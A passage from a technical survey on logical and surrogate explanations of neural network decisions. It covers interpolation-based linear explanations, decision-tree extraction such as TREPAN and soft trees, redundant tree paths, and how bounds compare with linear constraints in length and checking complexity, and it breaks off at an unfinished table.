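An OpenBox explanation cannot extend past the edge of its polytope, even where the network predicts the same class on the other side. Labbaf and colleagues avoid this built-in limit by extracting linear constraints from a proof. They use Craig interpolation in its original, non-probabilistic form, except that B is now negated, so A and B cannot both be true. The interpolant I follows from A and contradicts B.

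Here A is "the input is x", and B is the formula for the network together with the claim "the class is not c". A and B are inconsistent because the network assigns class c to x. Any interpolant I is then a valid explanation, because it is true of x (it follows from A) and sufficient for class c (it contradicts B). It mentions only features, since A contains no other variables. The solver proves in one query that A and B conflict, and the method constructs I from that proof.

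The proof has a simple form for linear inequalities. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, then by Farkas' lemma there are non-negative multipliers, called Farkas coefficients, with which the inequalities add up to a falsehood such as 0 > 0.5. The survey *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) takes this classical result as its starting point for linear arithmetic. Finding the coefficients takes little extra work. Blicha, Hyvärinen and colleagues note in *Using linear algebra in decomposition of Farkas interpolants* (2021) that interpolants can come directly from a refutation by the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities.

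In the running example, only the lower bounds on the two features matter to the proof:

A: x₁ ≥ 0.8 and x₂ ≥ 0.7

B: x₁ + x₂ < 1

With every multiplier equal to 1, the inequalities in A add up to x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5. Adding B, rewritten as −x₁ − x₂ > −1, cancels the variables and leaves 0 > 0.5. Adding up only the inequalities from A, as *Proof Tree Preserving Interpolation* (2017) describes, gives the interpolant x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5. The dual method adds up the inequalities from B instead and negates the result, which gives x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.

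Both are correct explanations of the "yes" at (0.8, 0.7). In logic, the first is stronger because it implies the second. For a reader, the second is better because it covers more inputs, and here it covers the entire class. Labbaf and colleagues also use an algorithm with an adjustable factor that produces interpolants between the two, and others that split the sum into separate parts. Applied to this example, the options are:

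| Way of forming the interpolant | Explanation | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the inequalities in A separate | x₁ ≥ 0.8 and x₂ ≥ 0.7 | 0.12 |
| Add up A | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Halfway | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.25 | 0.56 |
| Add up B and negate | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | 1 |

Keeping the inequalities separate always gives an interpolant at least as strong as their sum, as *Efficient Generation of Craig Interpolants in Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (2009) points out. This strength is a drawback for explaining a decision, because when A fixes every feature, the separate inequalities may do little more than repeat the input. This is probably why the strongest of the five variants that Labbaf and colleagues tried left every feature at its original value on all three of their data sets.

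Interpolation can also start from a box instead of a single point. The three boxes from relaxing the running example in different orders all have their lower corner on the diagonal, so adding the two lower bounds gives x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 regardless of the order. This example is unusually tidy, but an interpolant always covers at least everything its starting explanation covered.

### How long the formulas get

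A network with many ReLUs requires many small refutations of this kind. Labbaf and colleagues combine them with an algorithm that McMillan published in 2003, long before he chose bounds for his own explanations, and which tends to join the pieces with "and". They measured length in terms, meaning single equations or inequalities. For the variant they call weak, which corresponds to the last row of the table above, the averages follow a striking pattern:

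| Network | ReLUs | Rival classes | Sum | Average number of terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack risk | 50 | 1 | 51 | 51.0 |
| Obesity level | 40 | 6 | 46 | 46.1 |
| MNIST digits | 200 | 9 | 209 | 209.0 |

OpenBox needs exactly one inequality for each ReLU and one for each rival class to describe its polytope and classifier. The matching count suggests that these explanations have much the same structure, although interpolation could in principle produce other shapes.

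An explanation of this kind can contain about as many numbers as the network. The MNIST network, with 784 inputs, 200 hidden units and 10 outputs, has 158,800 connection weights. If each of the 209 inequalities includes every pixel, the explanation of a single digit has 163,856 coefficients. Another variant, designed to cover more inputs, averaged 67,330.6 terms on MNIST. Labbaf and colleagues can remove unnecessary terms afterwards, but on the MNIST network this step timed out for four of the five variants, including these two.

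### Comparison with intervals

The heart attack network, with 13 features, allows a direct comparison between boxes and linear constraints. Labbaf and colleagues first computed abductive explanations with single values, then widened these to intervals, and separately computed linear explanations with the weak variant. They also tried interpolation with the interval explanations as the starting point. The figures are averages per explanation:

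| Explanation | Features relaxed | Terms | Solver calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
| Intervals | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
| Linear constraints | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Linear constraints, starting from intervals | 100% | 63.5 | 1 | 2.53 |

Linear constraints were the fastest to compute and relaxed every feature, but their explanations had over five times as many terms as the interval explanations. The difference in length is even greater, because a bound contains one number and a linear constraint on 13 features can contain 14.

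The share of relaxed features is a weak measure of how much an explanation covers, because a feature counts as relaxed once it can leave its original value, even by a tiny amount. The strict limit on attempts to widen the intervals also put the interval method at a disadvantage. Labbaf and colleagues therefore also checked whether one region contained the other. They consistently found that the interval and linear explanations of the same decision covered overlapping regions, neither of which contained the other.

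The running example shows how this can happen. The box x₁ ≥ 0.55 and x₂ ≥ 0.45 contains the point (0.6, 0.5) but not (0.5, 1), and the reverse is true of the linear constraint x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5. The box also has almost twice the recall. A linear constraint can follow a sloping boundary, but how much an explanation covers still depends on where the method places its constraints. Only the explanations in the last row of the table, which started from intervals, were strictly larger than the interval explanations.

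So the evidence supports the claim that linear constraints can extend a given box, though the formula becomes much longer. It isn't enough to conclude that linear explanations cover more than boxes in general.

### Deeper networks

Interpolation scales well to large inputs because it needs only one query, regardless of the number of features. When Labbaf and colleagues enlarged MNIST images from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels, their method's running time stayed fairly stable while VeriX's rose steeply. When they added layers, however, their method slowed down faster than VeriX. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) addresses this slowdown by simplifying the proof based on which neurons are on or off for the given input.

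Kolárik and colleagues use the states of ReLUs at the input x in two ways. Guiding a ReLU means making the solver try its state at x first. This affects only the order of the search, so the explanation remains correct without extra conditions. Fixing a ReLU means removing the other state from the encoding. The proof then applies only to inputs that leave the ReLU in the same state, so the explanation must include an inequality that restricts it to those inputs. Kolárik and colleagues prove that adding these inequalities makes the explanation correct for the original network.

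In the three-feature network above, fixing both units at (1, 1, 3) adds 2x₁ + x₃ > 0 and x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃, which define the same polytope as OpenBox. Fixing every ReLU always confines the explanation to that polytope, where the network is a linear classifier that OpenBox can write down with matrix multiplications. Such an explanation can cover at most the part of the polytope that satisfies the classifier's own inequalities. Kolárik and colleagues compared their method with VeriX and with their earlier method, but not with OpenBox, so it is unclear how much the solver contributes when all ReLUs are fixed.

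A hybrid version leaves some of the ReLUs free. To choose which ones, it makes a small change to x that switches the network to a different class, and records which ReLUs change state along the way. These are likely to matter to the boundary between the two classes, so the method leaves them free and fixes the rest. In principle, an explanation can then cross from one linear piece into the next.

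Kolárik and colleagues tested networks with up to 14 layers on images and up to 8 on medical data. Each hidden layer had 50 units, and the time limit was 5 to 15 minutes per explanation. The earlier method never finished on networks with more than four layers. Fixing every ReLU was fastest on the medical data and on traffic signs, but it ran into timeouts on deeper networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The hybrid was usually the fastest or second fastest. VeriX was much slower than the new versions on images but slightly faster than all of them on the heart attack data. With 200 units per layer, VeriX failed on most of the image networks but did well on the medical ones.

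These networks are deep but narrow. Fourteen layers of 50 units make 700 ReLUs, while De Palma and colleagues ran their search for single-value explanations on a network with about 230,000. The comparison is also between a list of important pixels and a long formula, so it measures the computation needed for two different kinds of explanation.

On heart attack networks with one to four layers, fixing ReLUs made explanations broader, although one might expect it to make them narrower. Using a variant that stays close to the input, Kolárik and colleagues found that the explanations with every ReLU fixed contained all of those that came from guiding alone and 98 percent of the hybrid ones. They suggest that the simpler, convex problem is easier to generalize from. The result also means that the guided explanations never extended beyond a single linear piece, so for these networks, the unrestricted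 shape that is supposed to set interpolation apart from other methods made no difference.

### The claim to be more meaningful

Labbaf and colleagues describe their explanations as more meaningful than those of earlier methods because they relate features to each other and derive these relations from a proof of the classification. Both points are true, and both are reasons to expect a more faithful account of the network. But neither paper reports testing the explanations with readers. The evidence consists of plots, containment checks, term counts and running times.

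Labbaf and colleagues, however, conclude from their experiments that the basic explanations are too complicated to read, and Kolárik and colleagues acknowledge that theirs are just as complex. A VeriX explanation takes up a few kilobytes, while Kolárik and colleagues' explanations can reach tens or hundreds of megabytes. These sizes are plausible because 700 inequalities over the 3,072 inputs of a colour image can contain more than two million coefficients, which the solver stores as exact fractions.

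Kolárik and colleagues reply that a large formula can still be interpreted, because a computer can turn it into a picture within seconds. For MNIST, they compute the darkest image that still satisfies the explanation, which gives an impression of how much the digit could fade without changing class. On three sample digits, their explanations allowed large areas to darken, while VeriX allowed only a few isolated pixels to turn black. This is a fair reply to the complaint about megabytes, since nobody has to read the formula. But the picture shows only one point of the region. In the running example, the darkest point that satisfies x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 is (0.5, 0.5), which does not show that x₁ could fall to 0.3 if x₂ stayed at 0.7.

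Both papers plot medical data two features at a time, and Labbaf and colleagues discuss two ways of doing so. A projection marks every pair of values that some setting of the other features makes acceptable, so it tends to exaggerate the range of acceptable values. Projecting x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 onto x₁ gives the whole range from 0 to 1, which would suggest that x₁ doesn't matter. A slice holds the other features at their original values. With x₂ at 0.7, it gives x₁ ≥ 0.3, which is correct but applies only to that value of x₂. One slice from Labbaf and colleagues relates a high risk of heart attack to greater age and lower blood pressure, but only for patients who match the original one in the other 11 features.

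Slices can be useful. Sotoudeh and colleagues plotted one for a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, and found an area behind the aircraft where an intruder on the left could make the network recommend a weak left turn, towards the intruder. They computed the exact decision boundary in the slice directly from the network, without an explanation formula. A formula from interpolation also has a guarantee that covers inputs outside the slice, but the plot doesn't show which ones.

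## What does a decision tree add to separate rules?

A box or a polytope explains one decision at a time. To understand how a network treats its inputs in general, a person needs many such explanations and has to work out how they fit together. Each path of a decision tree is also a conjunction of conditions, but the paths already fit together because every input satisfies exactly one of them.

Separate rules can leave gaps and contradict each other. In the running example, the network outputs "yes" when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. The box x₁ ≥ 0.5 and x₂ ≥ 0.5 does not cover the point (0.9, 0.2). The rules "yes if x₁ ≥ 0.5" and "no if x₂ < 0.5" each have a precision of 0.75, but they give opposite classes at that point. Proven sufficient conditions never conflict, because the network assigns each input only one class. The paths of a decision tree never conflict either, even without a proof, because any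 two paths split at a test that an input either passes or fails.

A decision tree gives an answer for every input, but the reader can't tell from the tree which answers are wrong. With separate rules, the reader can at least see where no rule applies.

A tree also orders its tests, so a reader with a particular input only has to check the tests on one path. In a complete tree with 15 tests, the reader checks only four to classify any input.

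### The view of the whole model

A tree can also show in which group of inputs a feature matters, which is hard to see from single decisions. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) extracted a tree from a random forest that predicts the risk of diabetes from 384 features. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree assigned a low risk to anyone with one of several other diagnoses, such as a fungal infection of the nails. A physician said that these diagnoses have no known connection with diabetes. Patients with such a diagnosis probably had a lower risk because they had recently seen a doctor, who may have advised them on reducing it. In the data, patients over 50 with high cholesterol who had never visited a doctor did have a higher risk than those with one visit.

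The forest therefore gave a low risk to people who may have needed the doctor's advice to continue. An explanation of one patient's result might have mentioned the nail infection, but not that it mattered only in this group. A standard ranking of features by their influence on the whole forest also missed the effect, since none of these diagnoses was in its top 40. Because the forest predicted the true outcomes poorly, the tree was much more useful for finding a fault in the model than for learning about diabetes. The forest's F1 score was only 0.24 (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and 1 is perfect).

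### TREPAN

An ordinary tree learner works from a fixed set of examples. Each test divides them further, so the tests near the bottom of the tree rest on very few. Imitating a network removes this limit, because the network can label as many new inputs as the learner cares to generate. Craven and Shavlik used this in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* in 1996. Their algorithm, TREPAN, works as follows:

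1. Label the training examples with the network's outputs, and start with a tree that is a single leaf.
2. Pick the leaf with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the leaf.
3. If fewer than 1,000 examples arrive there, generate more inputs that satisfy all the tests on the path, and let the network label them.
4. Choose the test that best separates the classes, and give the leaf two children. (A TREPAN test may require at least m of n conditions to hold, instead of being a single bound.)
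5. For each child, query the network until it is clear whether nearly all inputs there have the same class. If they do, the child remains a leaf.
6. Repeat from step 2 until no leaf needs splitting or the tree reaches its maximum size.

The product in step 2 is the share of all inputs that reach the leaf and get the wrong class there. Before any test, the running example has a single leaf with a reach of 1, and either answer is wrong for half the inputs, so the product is 0.5. Testing x₁ ≥ 0.5 creates two leaves, each with a reach of 0.5 and a fidelity of 0.75, so each has a product of 0.125. These add up to 0.25, the share of inputs on which the tree now disagrees with the network. TREPAN always works on the leaf that contributes most to this disagreement.

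To generate an input, TREPAN draws each feature separately from the values in the training data, which can produce combinations that never occur in practice. Even if x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, TREPAN queries the network at points like (0.9, 0) and finds that both features matter. The resulting tree describes the network better, but a small tree may use some of its tests on inputs the network will never receive.

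Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on networks with a single hidden layer of at most 40 units, and limited the trees to 15 tests. They compared it with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns trees directly from the data:

| Data set | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in C4.5 tree | Tests in TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
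| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding (DNA) | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

The trees from TREPAN were smaller and more accurate than those from C4.5 on all four data sets, though the difference in accuracy on promoters was not statistically significant. But the tests in TREPAN's trees are more complex. The ten tests for protein coding contain 36 conditions in total.

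On the promoter data, the tree reproduces only about two fifths of the network's mistakes, so its fidelity is less impressive than it looks. The network is wrong on 9.4 percent of the test examples, the tree is wrong on 12.4 percent, and they disagree on 14.3 percent. With two classes, they disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so both are wrong on only (9.4 + 12.4 − 14.3) / 2, or about 3.75 percent, of the examples. Someone who consulted the tree to find out why the network had misclassified an example would usually find that the tree classified it correctly. On the voting data, by the same calculation, the tree reproduces more than four fifths of the network's mistakes.

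### Active sampling with bounds

Bastani and colleagues take more account of how features vary together. They fit a mixture of Gaussians to the training data, which describes the data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters. They then build the tree one test at a time. For each leaf, the algorithm draws a fixed number of new inputs from the part of the mixture inside the leaf's box, labels them with the model and finds the bound that most reduces the Gini impurity, weighted by the leaf's share of all inputs. Gini impurity is the probability that two random inputs from the same leaf have different classes. The algorithm splits the leaf where the reduction is largest, and repeats this until the tree reaches a chosen size.

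Bounds make it easy to sample inputs that reach a given leaf. The leaf is a box and features are independent within each cluster, so the algorithm can draw each feature separately from its own truncated bell curve. If the tests were linear constraints, the leaf would be a polytope with slanted sides, and the features could no longer be drawn separately. An older method, born-again trees, draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that miss the leaf, so very few remain for leaves deep in the tree.

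At the root of the running example, the impurity is 0.5. The test x₁ ≥ t reduces it by t(1 − t)/2, which is greatest at t = 0.5. The test x₂ ≥ 0.5 reduces it by the same amount as x₁ ≥ 0.5, so chance determines which feature the tree tests first. Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the number of samples grows, their tree approaches the one that the same step-by-step procedure would build from unlimited samples. Their proof requires the assumption that no such ties occur. Even the tree built from unlimited samples can differ from the model it imitates.

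Real models rarely have such exact ties, but the order of tests is still partly accidental. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the diabetes forest and compared them in pairs. With 2,000 samples per test, 52 percent of corresponding nodes had identical tests, and with 20,000 samples, 67 percent did. For born-again trees, the figures were 22 and 25 percent. The test at the top of a tree may therefore not be the most important one, and the order of tests further down is even less reliable as a guide to importance, because small differences higher up can change everything below them.

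Bastani and colleagues measured fidelity as an F1 score that treats the model's outputs as the correct answers. For neural networks, trees built with active sampling scored 0.956 on breast cancer data, 0.997 on skin diseases and 0.842 on prostate cancer. CART, another standard tree learner, scored 0.949, 0.964 and 0.820. Active sampling was better every time, but mostly by a small margin, and the data sets had only 97 to 569 examples. The two models they studied in detail, and whose explanations they tested on people, were not neural networks. They were the diabetes forest, with a tree of 31 nodes, and a controller that balances a pole on a cart, with a tree of 15 nodes. These results therefore provide little evidence about deep networks.

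Both methods use the model only to label inputs. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) presents an algorithm that also uses the network's internal values, and turns the network into a decision tree in polynomial time, faster than the best known methods for learning trees from data or queries. The algorithm assumes that, for each partial path from the tree's root, a weighted sum of the network's internal values shows whether an input satisfies that path. A network that meets this condition already computes the tree in some sense, and it isn't obvious how many real networks meet it.

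### Soft trees with linear tests

An oblique tree tests linear constraints, so it can represent a sloping boundary directly, while a tree of bounds approximates it in steps. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) trained oblique trees to imitate neural networks that classify images, where a bound on a single pixel is usually uninformative.

Their tests are soft, meaning that an input goes right with a certain probability instead of always going one way. At each node, this probability is

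p = σ(β(w · x + b)),

where w holds a weight for each pixel, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A large β makes the test nearly a plain yes or no. Each leaf contains fixed probabilities for the classes.

Soft tests allow gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, to adjust all the weights in the tree at once. The designer chooses the tree's size before training. Training tended to get stuck when a node sent almost every input the same way, so Frosst and Hinton added a penalty for uneven splits and halved it with each level down the tree. To pass on what the network had learned, they trained the tree on a blend of the true labels and the network's output probabilities.

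On MNIST, a tree of depth 8 reached 94.45 percent accuracy when trained on the true labels alone and 96.76 percent when trained with the network's help, compared with 99.21 percent for the network itself. On a data set of capital letters described by simple measurements, help from a group of networks raised the accuracy of a tree of depth 9 from 78.0 to 81.0 percent, still far below the group's 95.9 percent.

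Frosst and Hinton don't report fidelity, but their MNIST accuracies limit it to a narrow range. The tree is wrong on 3.24 percent of the images and the network on 0.79 percent, so they disagree on at least 2.45 percent and at most 4.03 percent. Fidelity is therefore between 96.0 and 97.5 percent. This is high, but the tree makes about four times as many errors as the network. The network classifies most of the images the tree gets wrong correctly, so the tree can't explain the network's decisions on those images.

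Frosst and Hinton avoid this problem by using the tree instead of the network to classify new images. The explanation then describes the model that made the decision, but the tree is less accurate than the network. They also prefer a single tree to methods like LIME because LIME has to fit a new model for every region of interest.

To explain a decision, Frosst and Hinton take the leaf that the input is most likely to reach and list the tests on its path. Each test has 784 weights and a constant, so a path of eight tests contains 6,280 numbers. They display the weights as images, some of which are quite informative. For example, one test in a smaller tree separates threes from eights based on the ink in the two gaps that, if filled, would turn a 3 into an 8. But the image doesn't show the constant, so a viewer can't tell how much ink is enough.

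The tests listed along the path to the chosen leaf can also be false of the input. Suppose the root sends an input right with probability 0.55, and the next node on the right divides it evenly between two leaves, giving each a probability of 0.275. If the node on the left sends nearly everything to one leaf, that leaf has a probability of almost 0.45 and determines the answer, although the input narrowly passed the test for going right. Sharper tests make this mismatch less likely, but until it is ruled out for a given input, the path is not strictly a predicate that explains the decision.

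### Exact trees

A ReLU network can be converted into an oblique tree without loss of fidelity, because the network is linear once we fix which ReLUs are on. *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues, 2023) does this with "typed affine decision structures". The method passes formulas through the network in place of numbers. At each ReLU, it adds a test for whether the weighted sum is positive, and carries forward the formula for the sum if it is and 0 if it isn't. At the end of every path, the outputs are linear functions of the features, and further tests can compare them to find the class.

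For the three-feature network of Labbaf and colleagues, where h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₃), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) and the output is class 1 when h₁ ≥ 4h₂, the tree first tests whether h₁ is on, then whether h₂ is on:

| h₁ | h₂ | Class 1 when |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 4x₂ |
| on | off | always |
| off | on | never |
| off | off | always |

Only one of the four cases needs a final comparison, because earlier tests determine the class in the other three. Schlüter and colleagues remove such unnecessary tests automatically and merge subtrees that compute the same function, so the result is strictly a graph, not a tree. Four tests still remain in this example (one for h₁, one for h₂ on each branch, and the comparison), although the single test 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 4x₂ would give the correct class for every input. The conversion reproduces the network's computation, which may be far more complicated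 than a rule that gives the same answers.

The tree can be enormous, because each on-off pattern that can occur needs its own path. Schlüter and colleagues give a worst case that grows exponentially with network size, both for calculating with these structures and for checking whether two are equivalent. They illustrate the method on a two-input "exclusive or" network and note that scaling it to digit recognition requires special measures.

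A single path is much more manageable than the whole tree, but it describes the same region as an OpenBox explanation, so the exact tree adds nothing to the explanation of one decision. It is more useful for questions about the whole network. Schlüter and colleagues can subtract the structures for two networks to get a third that shows exactly where the networks' outputs differ and by how much.

### Unnecessary tests

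The conjunction of conditions on a path is sufficient for the tree's answer, but some of those conditions may be unnecessary. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) gives the example of a tree for "x₁ or x₂", with true-or-false variables. The tree tests x₁ first and answers "yes" if it is true. Otherwise, it tests x₂ and answers "yes" if x₂ is true and "no" if it is false. On the path where x₁ is false and x₂ is true, the condition on x₁ is unnecessary because x₂ being true is enough for a "yes".

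An input with x₁ false and x₂ true follows the path "x₁ false, x₂ true". A true x₂ is enough for a "yes" whatever x₁ is, so the path includes "x₁ false" only because the tree tests x₁ first. A reader could easily think that a false x₁ contributes to the "yes", when it removes one of the two ways of getting a "yes".

Testing x₂ first only moves the problem to the other variable. For "or" with m variables, every exact tree has a path with m tests where one would be enough. The tree needs all of its tests, since removing any of them would make some of its answers wrong. The extra tests on a path are redundant only when we read the path as the reason for an answer.

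Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, measured how common this is. They trained trees with two tools on 67 public data sets, and counted a path as redundant if it tested at least one feature that its answer didn't depend on. On average, 32.1 percent of paths were redundant with Interpretable AI, a tool designed to produce readable trees, and 46.9 percent with an older tool called ITI. All 24 trees that they list from textbooks, surveys and other papers also have at least one redundant path. Even in the small trees produced by algorithms that search for the best sparse tree, between 55 and 75 percent of paths were redundant.

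This matters more in deeper trees. The Interpretable AI trees had at most six levels, so a redundant path usually contained only one or two unnecessary features. In a much deeper tree for thyroid disease, one path had 40 tests, although five or six features were enough to guarantee the answer. The 40 tests don't involve 40 different features, because deep trees often test the same feature several times. Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. They didn't test whether the extra conditions mislead people.

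Their algorithm drops unnecessary features from a path one at a time, as the standard algorithm for abductive explanations does, but each check only requires a walk through the tree, whereas checks on a network require a verifier. Processing all the paths in an Interpretable AI tree took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 70 seconds to train the tree. As with networks, a shorter reason may still exist, and finding the shortest is much harder (NP-hard).

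The shortened reasons keep the path's bounds, so they don't need to be widened as abductive explanations of networks do. They still cover every input, and they can't conflict because each one guarantees the tree's answer, but they can overlap. When x₁ and x₂ are both true, for example, "x₁ true" and "x₂ true" are equally good reasons for the "yes". Shortening every path therefore turns the tree back into separate rules, but without the gaps and contradictions that such rules often have.

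If the tree is a surrogate, the guarantee applies to the tree and not to the network. The tree for the running example first tests x₁ ≥ 0.5, then tests x₂ ≥ 0.25 if that holds and x₂ ≥ 0.75 if it doesn't. Two of its four paths contain a redundant condition. The point (0.3, 0.8) follows the path x₁ < 0.5 and x₂ ≥ 0.75, but the tree answers "yes" whenever x₂ ≥ 0.75, so the bound on x₁ can be dropped. Dropping it also happens to make the explanation match the network better, raising its precision from 0.75 to 0.875 and its recall from 0.19 to 0.44. With another network, the larger region could include inputs where the tree often disagrees with the network. The fidelity that State and colleagues report for each leaf applies only to the full path, so anyone who shortens the path has to measure its precision again.

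## How do the three languages compare in length and in the difficulty of checking?

Every bound is also a linear constraint, so a conjunction of bounds is a conjunction of linear constraints with the same number of atoms, and a tree of bounds is an oblique tree. Allowing linear constraints therefore never makes the shortest description longer. Replacing linear constraints with bounds can make it much longer, and where the boundary slopes, no finite number of bounds describes the region exactly.

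### Boxes under a slope

In the running example, the network outputs "yes" when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 on the unit square. Suppose an explanation may use m boxes joined by "or", all of them inside the "yes" region. To cover as much as possible, each box should extend up to x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 and have its lower corner on the diagonal. The m corners then divide the diagonal into m + 1 pieces, and along each piece the boxes leave a small right triangle uncovered. If the pieces have widths g₁, …, gₘ₊₁ along the x₁ axis, the total uncovered area is

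(g₁² + … + gₘ₊₁²) / 2.

The widths add up to 1, so the uncovered area is smallest when every width is 1/(m + 1), which makes the area 1/(2(m + 1)). The whole region has area 1/2, so the boxes miss at least 1/(m + 1) of it and cover at most m/(m + 1).

One box covers at most half the region, nine cover 90 percent, and 99 cover 99 percent. Each box takes two bounds, so the 99 boxes use 198 bounds and still cover slightly less of the region than the one linear constraint.

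A tree of bounds needs fewer tests if it is allowed to make mistakes on both sides of the diagonal. Such a tree can cut the square into k vertical strips of equal width and put one bound on x₂ in each strip, at the height where the diagonal crosses the middle of the strip. It is then wrong in two small triangles per strip, with a total area of 1/(4k) across all strips. With k = 2 this is the tree from the earlier sections, which is wrong on 1/8 of the square. With k = 25 it is wrong on 1 percent and has 49 tests, 24 to find the strip and 25 on x₂. The tests on x₁ can be arranged as a binary search, so each input goes through at most six of the 49 tests.

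More features make boxes much worse. Take d features between 0 and 1, and the region

x₁ + … + x_d ≥ d − 1.

It is easier to think about how far each feature falls short of 1. The region contains the inputs whose shortfalls add up to at most 1, and its volume is 1/d!. A box that allows feature i a shortfall of up to yᵢ fits inside the region if y₁ + … + y_d ≤ 1. Its volume is the product of the yᵢ, which is greatest when each of them is 1/d. The best single box therefore covers

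d! / dᵈ

of the region. That is 50 percent for two features, 22 percent for three and about 0.04 percent for ten. Covering even half of the ten-feature region takes at least 1,378 boxes, against one linear constraint with ten weights.

This region is an unfavourable case because it is a small corner of the cube. With the same ten weights and a constant of 1 instead of 9, the region is nearly the whole cube, and the box that requires every feature to be at least 0.1 covers 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, of it. These figures also assume inputs are spread evenly. If real inputs cluster far from the boundary, a few boxes may cover most of them.

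### Exact lengths for yes-or-no features

When every feature is either true or false, a finite number of rules can describe any region exactly, so we can compare exact lengths. Here a rule is a conjunction of bounds, each of which requires one feature to be true or false. The table gives the shortest description of two conditions in each form:

| Condition for "yes" | Rules joined by "or" | Linear constraints joined by "and" | Leaves of a tree |
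|---|---|---|---|
| At least 6 of 11 features are true | 462 | 1 | 924 |
| Both features are true in at least one of ten pairs | 10 | at least 512 | at least 1,024 |

For the condition on 11 features, a rule that covers an input with exactly six true features must require all six, because otherwise it would also cover an input with only five true. Such a rule can't cover any other input with exactly six true, so each of the 462 ways of choosing six features needs its own rule. Each "yes" path of a tree is a rule, so the tree needs at least 462 "yes" leaves. The same argument applied to inputs with exactly five true features shows that it also needs at least 462 "no" leaves. A tree that tests the features in order and stops as soon as the answer is settled has exactly 462 of each.

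The condition on pairs, "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄) or …" with k pairs, takes k short rules, but a tree for it has at least 2ᵏ leaves. This is because there are 2ᵏ inputs in which exactly one feature of each pair is true, and no two of them share a leaf. All of them get a "no", and the path of each must test the false feature of every pair. If it skipped one, making that feature true would complete a pair, but the input would still reach the same "no" leaf. Any two of these inputs differ in some pair, so a feature that is false in the first is true in the second. The first input's path tests that feature, so the second input ends at a different leaf.

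A conjunction of linear constraints also does badly on this condition. Suppose one constraint excludes two of these "no" inputs, and they differ in at least two pairs. Swapping feature values between them in two of those pairs can give one input both features of the first pair and neither of the second, and the other input the reverse. Both inputs now contain a complete pair, so they are "yes" inputs and must satisfy the constraint. But the swaps don't change the total of the two weighted sums, which was too low for both to satisfy it. Two inputs excluded by the same constraint can therefore differ in only one pair. Three of these inputs can't all differ from one another in only one pair, so each constraint excludes at most two. The conjunction therefore needs at least 2ᵏ⁻¹ constraints, or 512 for ten pairs.

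Linear constraints are no worse than bounds only if they can use the same connectives. If "or" is allowed, the ten constraints x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2, x₃ + x₄ ≥ 2 and so on are enough.

The comparison also slightly favors rules, because the ten rules account only for "yes" while the tree covers both classes. By the same argument, accounting for "no" would take at least 1,024 rules. Any tree can be rewritten as rules with one rule per leaf, so a rule set never needs more rules than the tree has leaves, but a reader who has only the "yes" rules must treat every input they don't cover as "no".

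### Why checking a network is hard

Proving that a given explanation is sufficient for a ReLU network's decision can be hard. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, show that checking sufficiency is coNP-complete even when the features are yes-or-no and the explanation only fixes some of them. Running the network once is enough to verify a counterexample, but no known method can always rule out counterexamples quickly.

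The reason is that a ReLU network can compute any logical formula. With inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(1 − x) computes "not x" and ReLU(x + y − 1) computes "x and y", and we can build every other connective from these two. Given a formula, we can therefore build a network of similar size that outputs "yes" if the formula is true and "no" otherwise. For this network, the empty explanation, which fixes no features, is sufficient for "no" exactly when no assignment of truth values makes the formula true. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the satisfiability problem (SAT), the standard example of a problem with no known fast algorithm. A checker that was fast on every network would therefore also solve SAT quickly.

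Checking a polytope explanation is in the same complexity class as checking a box. The verifier already works with a large set of linear inequalities, and a polytope adds a few more. Interval arithmetic is simpler for boxes, but the worst case comes from the network's on-off patterns, which exist whatever language the explanation uses.

### Trees and linear classifiers compared

Barceló and colleagues asked whether anything in complexity theory corresponds to the common belief that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. They compared three kinds of model with yes-or-no features: trees (strictly, a generalization in which branches may merge), classifiers with a single linear constraint, and ReLU networks. For each, they asked how hard it is to answer several questions about a decision. Some of these questions concern sufficient reasons, which are like abductive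 explanations except that they need not be minimal. The explanation is therefore always a conjunction of fixed values, and only the form of the model changes. The results bear on explanation languages because a surrogate tree or linear constraint is itself a small model, about which a reader may have further questions.

| Question | Tree | Linear classifier | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
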